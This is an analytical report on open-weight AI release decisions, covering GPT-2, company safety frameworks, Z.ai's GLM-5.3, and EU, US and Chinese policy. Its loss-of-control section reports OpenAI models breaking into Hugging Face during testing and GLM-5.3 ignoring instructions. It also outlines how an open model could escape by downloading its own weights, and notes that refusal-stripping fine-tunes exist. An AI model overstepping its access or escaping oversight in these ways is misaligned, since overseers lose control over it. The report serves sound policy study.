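A developer with a finished model can publish the weights at once, keep them private, or widen access in steps and decide later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps in 2019, and Z.ai did the same much faster with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Most leading developers now have written rules for such decisions, though few of the rules cover open weights in detail.

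### GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English, better than any earlier model, and OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. Some researchers thought the fear was exaggerated and objected that they could not check OpenAI's results. OpenAI released the second-smallest version in May, the third in August and the largest on 5 November.

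Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave several universities early access. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news articles. The average score was 6.07 out of ten for the second-smallest version, 6.72 for the second-largest and 6.91 for the largest. Releasing the largest version therefore seemed to add little to what people could already do, and OpenAI counted this as a reason to release it.

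Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the largest model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but the company thought it too unreliable to use alone.

In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and recommended staged release to other developers. The lack of evidence could mean that the stages worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The stages did produce useful information, because each release was a larger version of the same model and OpenAI could see how people used one before it published the next.

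Other people's efforts to reproduce GPT-2 limited how long OpenAI could usefully withhold the largest version. In August 2019 two students from Brown University published their own copy of that version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but decided against it after discussions with OpenAI and others.

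### What company frameworks require

Companies began writing general policies for dangerous models a few years later, and these became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model's abilities have crossed a threshold, the company must apply safeguards it chose in advance. A lower threshold might restrict the model to verified customers, and a higher one might rule out public release. Nearly all published policies cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

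The 2025 versions of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework show how companies divide up the decision to release.

| | Who decides | What the company tests | What stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Senior leaders, after specialists have reviewed the results | Whether the model helps someone carry out specific catastrophic scenarios | Significant help towards a catastrophe, until safeguards reduce the risk. If the model would uniquely enable one, development stops too |
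| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Dangerous abilities, and whether the safeguards work | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An internal governance body | Whether the model is approaching a "critical capability level" | Reaching such a level without an adequate written argument that deployment is safe |

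All three policies let a company release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. That condition is much harder to meet for an open-weight model, which keeps only the safeguards built into its weights. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" level even after the company retrained it to test the worst case. If it had, OpenAI would have needed reliable safeguards in the weights themselves, which nobody has yet built.

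Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger protection against weight theft for more dangerous models. Publishing the weights of a model that needs this protection would seem to conflict with the framework. Google does publish the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

Meta had published more powerful open-weight models than either company when it wrote its 2025 framework. Özcan and colleagues found that it released its Llama 4 models that year without a public assessment against the framework, which did not commit it to publishing one. Mistral, another leading publisher of weights, had only a framework for moderating users' input, with no further tests of capability. Without common standards, one company can release a model with hardly any evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to release.

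Meta has since written an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of developers acknowledging that methods for monitoring models after release are still underdeveloped.

Even thorough testing may not show whether a model is safe to release. Zhang notes that in February 2026, after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release the model as a service and keep monitoring its use, but a developer with the same doubts about an open-weight model could not have recalled the weights after releasing them.

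### A framework for open weights

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 addresses this difference directly. It is voluntary guidance for open-weight models close to the frontier, and it adapts a more general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A developer assesses four things:

- **Deployment environment** is where people use the model and under what rules. After an open release it can be anything from a hospital to a criminal's private server.
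- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users need no special skill.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without safeguards, including anything a well-resourced actor could add by fine-tuning.
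- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. It includes the state of computer security, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and people's ability to recognise deception.

The first three determine how much risk the release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the four together but give no formula or numerical limits. They add that whether a release crosses the threshold depends on the resilience of "the receiving society", but a free download reaches every society at once, including those with the weakest defences.

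Open-weight models should have lower capability thresholds than closed ones, because more people can misuse them and the developer cannot intervene. The assessment then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others have modified the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for reporting problems |
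| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict access or widen it in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and assess the model again |

### An invented model in the framework

Suppose a developer builds a programming model called Heron and tests it on 20 simulated attacks on company networks. The numbers below, including the thresholds, are made up.

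| | Heron as a closed service | Heron as a free download |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | With all safeguards on | After experts have fine-tuned it for hacking |
| Attacks completed | 2 | 6 |
| Yellow zone starts at | 5 | 4 |
| Red zone starts at | 12 | 10 |
| Result | Green | Yellow |

Most of the difference comes from the version tested. The developer lowers the thresholds only slightly, to allow for the loss of monitoring and bans. The test already accounts for the loss of Heron's refusals, so lowering the thresholds much further for that reason would count the same danger twice.

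Heron runs on a single rented server, so a skilled criminal could use it without much money. A professional team could also publish a version that refuses nothing. The best existing open-weight model completes four of the attacks, so Heron would add to a danger that already exists. Large software makers could fix the flaws it finds within a week or two, but small hospitals might take months. The developer keeps Heron in the yellow zone and gives security teams access through an API.

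Three months later, the developer repeats the tests. If another company has published a model that completes seven attacks and hospitals have improved their defences, the developer may move Heron to the green zone. If a new tool lets Heron complete eleven attacks, the model moves to red and the developer postpones release. If the developer had published the weights at the start, it could still have changed the label to red, but it could then only have helped others defend themselves.

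Tse and colleagues do not specify what result should move a model from yellow to green, so two careful developers could treat Heron differently. They do recommend basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with closed ones. A model that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the frontier would get standard tests, and one well below it would get only light checks. That comparison can mislead, because a model well below the closed frontier may still be the best one available to people whom closed services turn away.

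### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. It wrote in the model card that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security holes, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model became better at exploiting them than Z.ai had intended.

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would take about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. The company described using software to screen risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training would come with every copy of the weights. Z.ai also restricted the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after publication.

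*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to the model in what it called "controlled settings". *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, among those that had tested the model with Z.ai, though some may not have been launch partners. Subscribers could also use the model before its weights were released. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that it was available through Z.ai's coding service, which cost from $18 a month.

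Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. eWeek reported that at the launch the company published its list of flaws its models had found in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel. It also offered to check selected open-source programs for security holes. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously publicly delayed the release of weights for safety reasons.

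Users of OpenRouter and other services tried the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. By 27 August, Z.ai had revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

Z.ai released the weights of the full GLM-5.3 on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. The company said it had used the time for a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks, but none measures how well the safeguards work. Within weeks, the download page listed 37 compressed versions made by other people.

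### What a two-week delay can achieve

A delay prevents the harm people would have done with the weights during that time. In the earlier example of attacks on small companies, a release added $5 million of expected harm a year, so a two-week delay would prevent about $190,000. If defenders used those weeks to make repairs that cut the added harm by a tenth, they would prevent another $500,000 in the first year after release. A short delay therefore helps most when defenders can act on what they learn during it.

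Two weeks is a short time to find and repair security flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details, and users then still have to install the update. Z.ai's partners could find flaws in important programs and warn their maintainers, but many repairs would have reached users only after the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues argue that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April gave defenders a head start on attackers. That head start had already lasted more than four months when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The two-week delay added about 7 per cent to the lag of six to seven months in hacking that Barry measured for GLM-5.3.

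The delay could have mattered more if the evaluation had found a reason not to publish. Z.ai could still have cancelled the release, but it had already announced an approximate date and did not say publicly what result would have led it to cancel. The safeguards it strengthened during the delay also did badly in Anthropic's tests a month later.

Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice in their framework. They write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Their source is Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, which described what the company intended to do over the following two weeks. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai. The example shows that a company can publish a powerful model's weights in stages, but Tse and colleagues include no test results from those two weeks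 and do not say which of the framework's zones GLM-5.3 belonged in.

Delaying a release is still better than publishing immediately. The delay gave outsiders notice that a model much better at hacking would soon be permanently available, and gave some of them time to use it to look for vulnerabilities. A longer delay, with published criteria for cancelling the release, would have made the decision easier to trust.

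### Loss of control

The framework leaves out the risk that people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues excluded it because they found "no substantial evidence" that open-weight release makes such a loss of control more likely than closed release does. They intend to add the risk if evidence appears.

Recent incidents partly support the exclusion. OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so keeping a model's weights private does not ensure that it stays within its limits.

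OpenAI could cut off access to the unreleased model involved, but no developer could do that for every copy of an open-weight model. A closed model that escaped would have to steal its own weights before it could run on other computers, while an open-weight model could download them, though it would still need powerful machines. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model so that it no longer accepts correction, just as they can remove its refusals.

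Evidence about any of this would be hard to collect from private machines. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) did report that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignoring instructions in some of the company's tests. This is a reason to test for the problem before release, but ignoring an instruction is much less serious than escaping human control, and the result does not show that open-weight models ignore instructions more often than closed ones.

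Excluding loss of control also leaves a gap in Tse and colleagues' framework. They adopt their red lines from the earlier framework, and one of those lines concerns loss of control. A developer is therefore supposed to suspend the release of a model that crosses it, but gets no method for working out how publication would change the danger. Leaving the risk out may be reasonable given current evidence, but it is a weak basis for deciding to release a model, because the release can't be reversed when better evidence arrives.

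### When a rival may release anyway

Developers make these decisions in competition with one another. Z.ai's finances were poor enough that an analyst quoted by eWeek called its commercial position "completely unsustainable", and losing customers to a faster rival does serious harm to such a company. Zhang notes that this pressure discourages any single developer from holding back, and that nobody knows whether companies would keep their safety commitments under it.

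Developers often argue that competition makes restraint pointless. If another company will soon publish an equally capable model, they reason, attackers will get the ability anyway, and the cautious developer will lose users and influence without preventing any harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly reflected this argument by allowing the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce its decision and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

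The argument that a release does little harm because a rival will publish an equivalent model anyway is sound once the rival's model is out. Before that, it depends on how likely the rival is to publish and how soon. Suppose a release would add $5 million of harm a year, spread evenly, and there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model in three months and a 30 per cent chance that nobody will publish one that year. By holding back for the year, the developer prevents $1.25 million of harm in the first three months. It also has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the remaining $3.75 million, or another $1.125 million on average. Holding back therefore prevents nearly half of the $5 million on average, even though the rival will probably release.

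When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, no other open-weight model had come close to its ExploitBench score. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a leading closed model in British hacking tests, 68 days later. If Moonshot would have released its model regardless of what Z.ai did, Z.ai's release gave attackers this kind of help about ten weeks earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

However, Moonshot might have decided differently if Z.ai had kept its weights private. Companies watch one another, and they can copy a rival's caution as well as its haste. A developer that assumes its rivals will release their models anyway is therefore ignoring its own influence on them. Reuters noted that Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos, and Wagner described it as that programme "with Chinese characteristics". In 2019 the Brown students released their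 copy of GPT-2, but Leahy decided not to release his.

Some companies argue that it is better for a responsible developer to release first. This makes sense if the first model attracts users who would otherwise adopt a less careful company's product. But releasing first does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker can download both models and choose the one with weaker safeguards.

A developer that expects a rival to publish can also finish its own tests, keep the weights ready and wait. If the rival publishes, the developer can follow within days. It will lose the publicity and early users that come from being first. These may be worth a great deal to the company, but they do not make the release any safer.

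## How governments limit or exempt open-weight release

Governments can impose rules on all developers, whereas company frameworks bind only the companies that adopt them. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States bans developers from publishing weights. The EU places duties on developers of the most capable models, open or closed. The US government asks some closed developers to submit their models for testing but reportedly leaves out open-weight models. China encourages open release but has proposed export controls that could restrict it.

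### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Offering a download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, so a Chinese company that publishes weights there has the same duties as a European one.

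Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the main exemption.

| Duty under the AI Act | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
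| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model for free, publish its weights, and describe its architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code, so the Act's test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's. Mixtral, for example, could still qualify even though it failed the Initiative's test.

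Llama 2's licence would not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, because the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require companies with many users to get separate permission. GLM-5.3's licence would probably fail too, though it is a harder case. Z.ai requires very large hosts to undergo what it calls a security review, and the guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria. But the requirement depends on a company's revenue, and Z.ai decides what the review covers.

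### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Researchers often estimate this figure with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

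Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although R1 performed close to OpenAI's best model when it came out.

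The threshold can therefore miss a capable model trained with little computing. The Commission can still designate such a model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than one would expect from the computing used to train it.

The limit on the exemption makes sense because publishing weights and usage information gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain, but does not make a dangerous model safer. The Act therefore still requires testing.

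Some of the duties fit open release badly. Developers must protect a model with systemic risk against theft, which matters little once anyone can download it. They must also track serious incidents, although they cannot see how people use the model on their own machines. The duties allow publication but require developers to assess and reduce the risks first.

People who modify another developer's model usually don't take on a provider's obligations. Under the guidelines, they do so only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This spares thousands of small developers a lot of paperwork. It also means that someone who removes a model's refusals with little computing does not become its provider. An unrelated company that used modest computing to fine-tune GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would probably have stayed below the limit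 too.

### What the EU can enforce

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers of models already on the market, including Llama 3.1 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a small company, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is more than a third of Z.ai's 2024 revenue, though the EU might struggle to collect it from a company with no European assets.

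Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Once the weights are public, such a request affects only the official download. The Commission's power to evaluate an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release, which requires the AI Office to act quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

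### The United States before Kimi K3

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. It would work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
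2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model, but it left the government's other powers unchanged. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A voluntary testing scheme therefore did not guarantee that release would stay free of mandatory controls.

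The administration was more cautious with Chinese developers. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling to them. On 17 June 2026, a month before Kimi K3 appeared, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the administration had delayed the listings to avoid angering Beijing.

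### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July put President Trump under pressure to respond to Chinese models, which many companies preferred to stronger but more expensive American ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026).

On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the administration were reviving earlier attempts to restrict Chinese models. 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of that report, lists four measures that officials had considered:

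- adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List;
- publishing official warnings about them, to discourage American companies from using their models;
- allowing companies to use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for leaked data;
- restricting the models under powers meant to protect supply chains, for which the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules in 2025 before officials worried about innovation stopped them.

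Limits on government procurement are another option under discussion, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Officials seemed to prefer pressuring American users rather than imposing an outright ban. By mid-November they had imposed no restrictions on Chinese AI companies over their models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

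### A testing framework without open weights

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework but did not make it public (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials went through it with AI companies the next day. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

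The scope of the exemption is uncertain because the text is secret. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as covering models made by American companies. *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (观察者网, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese models are exempt as well. The difference has little practical effect, since a Chinese developer was unlikely to volunteer its model to the NSA. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) reports that open-weight models might still face review later if their abilities jump.

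The exemption can reasonably be defended because open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months, so a government that tests the best closed models learns roughly what open ones will soon be able to do. But those tests don't measure how easily users can remove an open model's safeguards. A developer can also withdraw a closed model if tests show it is dangerous, whereas nobody can recall an open model after release, so a government that exempts open models gives up the chance to find their dangers in time.

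American agencies can test open-weight models without the framework, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. CAISI could warn people about the model, but it had no power to make Moonshot delay the release.

### Disclosure and chips

On 16 November the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, with immediate effect. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences, which officials decide case by case. The rule addresses a gap in the ban on selling the best chips to China, because Chinese companies could still rent them elsewhere.

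Two days later Reuters reported that officials were considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb said it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through American providers, which keep its data separate. Two House committee chairmen were already investigating American companies' use of Chinese models.

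A disclosure rule would need to define "Chinese model", because an American company may use a model that someone else built on Qwen and whose name doesn't indicate its origin. Customers would also learn only where a model came from, not whether it was safe or whether their data ever left the United States.

| US measure in 2026 | Status | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Order on early government access, 2 June | In force, but developers take part voluntarily | Creates no duty to seek approval before publication |
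| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Binding while it lasted | None directly, since both models are closed |
| Entity List for DeepSeek and others | Approved by a committee in 2025 but not carried out | None so far |
| Limits on American use of Chinese models, July | Only reported | None so far |
| Testing framework, 4 August | Voluntary and unpublished | Reportedly leaves them out |
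| Rule on remote access to chips, 16 November | Binding | May slow the training of new Chinese models |
| Disclosure of Chinese models, November | Only reported | None so far |

### China's support for openness and its limits

On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and openness in AI. In the same speech he called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and China's main regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal weight. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance the two, and warns against reading Xi's call for openness as unconditional support.

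Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by informal pressure. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because Chinese users must identify themselves to get online and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

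The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October would limit release by covering the deployment of restricted models abroad. According to AsiaOne, the draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

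The exemption covers models that people can already download, but a new model is not public until its developer releases it. A developer would apparently need a licence before releasing a model on the restricted list, even if the process were simple. The final rules could therefore leave open release almost untouched or let officials block the release of any frontier model, depending on how they define the list and how readily officials grant licences. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

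### What an American ban could reach

A US ban on Chinese open-weight models would affect hosting companies first. They have offices, bank accounts and known customers, so the government could order them to stop serving a model. This would disrupt a lot of ordinary business, since Chinese open-weight models process roughly 60 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter.

The government could also forbid companies to run the models on their own machines. Large companies would mostly obey, because they face audits and lawsuits. Small firms would be much harder to inspect, and individual laptops harder still. The government could order American sites such as Hugging Face to remove the model files, but foreign sites could still offer them. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

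A ban would hurt criminals least, because they can keep the copies they have, download new models from abroad and ignore the law against using them. Amodei made this point in his July reply to the industry letter, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. A ban would do more to keep American companies from depending on China, a dependence that worries some officials as much as misuse does.

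Adding a developer to the Entity List restricts what Americans may sell to it, but doesn't ban its models, because downloading free weights isn't a sale to the developer. A listing might still discourage companies from using the models, and it would make it harder for the developer to get chips and other American supplies.

Controls on chips affect future models, since developers need chips to train them, but cannot weaken a model that is already public. The controls may even encourage open release. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those users.

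### Mandatory testing instead of a ban

The main alternative to a ban is mandatory testing of all capable models, which Amodei proposed in July along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Testing has a clear advantage over a ban based on nationality, because regulators can allow a harmless Chinese model and stop a dangerous American one. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk come closest to this proposal, though developers do much of the testing themselves.

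A testing rule still needs consequences for a model that fails. The US government could stop an American developer from publishing the model, which would prevent irreversible harm. It could not stop a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. If Moonshot refused the test or its model failed, the government could only bar American hosts and businesses from offering or using the model, and that restriction would have the same gaps as a ban.

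Few people publicly defend a complete ban, and Amodei opposes one. Parts of the administration are pushing for a ban, and an unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies propose banning open models every three to five months. Most of the American technology industry opposes both a ban and mandatory testing, according to 观察者网's account of the Bloomberg report. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would have a large say in its safety reviews.

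Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, favours replacing Chinese models with safer American ones. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and give those models preference in its own purchasing. This would give customers an alternative without banning any models, but it would not stop an attacker from choosing a Chinese one. The American models' safeguards would also have to withstand tampering far better than any existing ones.

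Hedlin also argues that strong American open-weight models would make it easier to agree with China on safety standards, because both governments would accept limits on their own companies. Such an agreement could require tests before release in the two countries where nearly all leading open-weight developers work.
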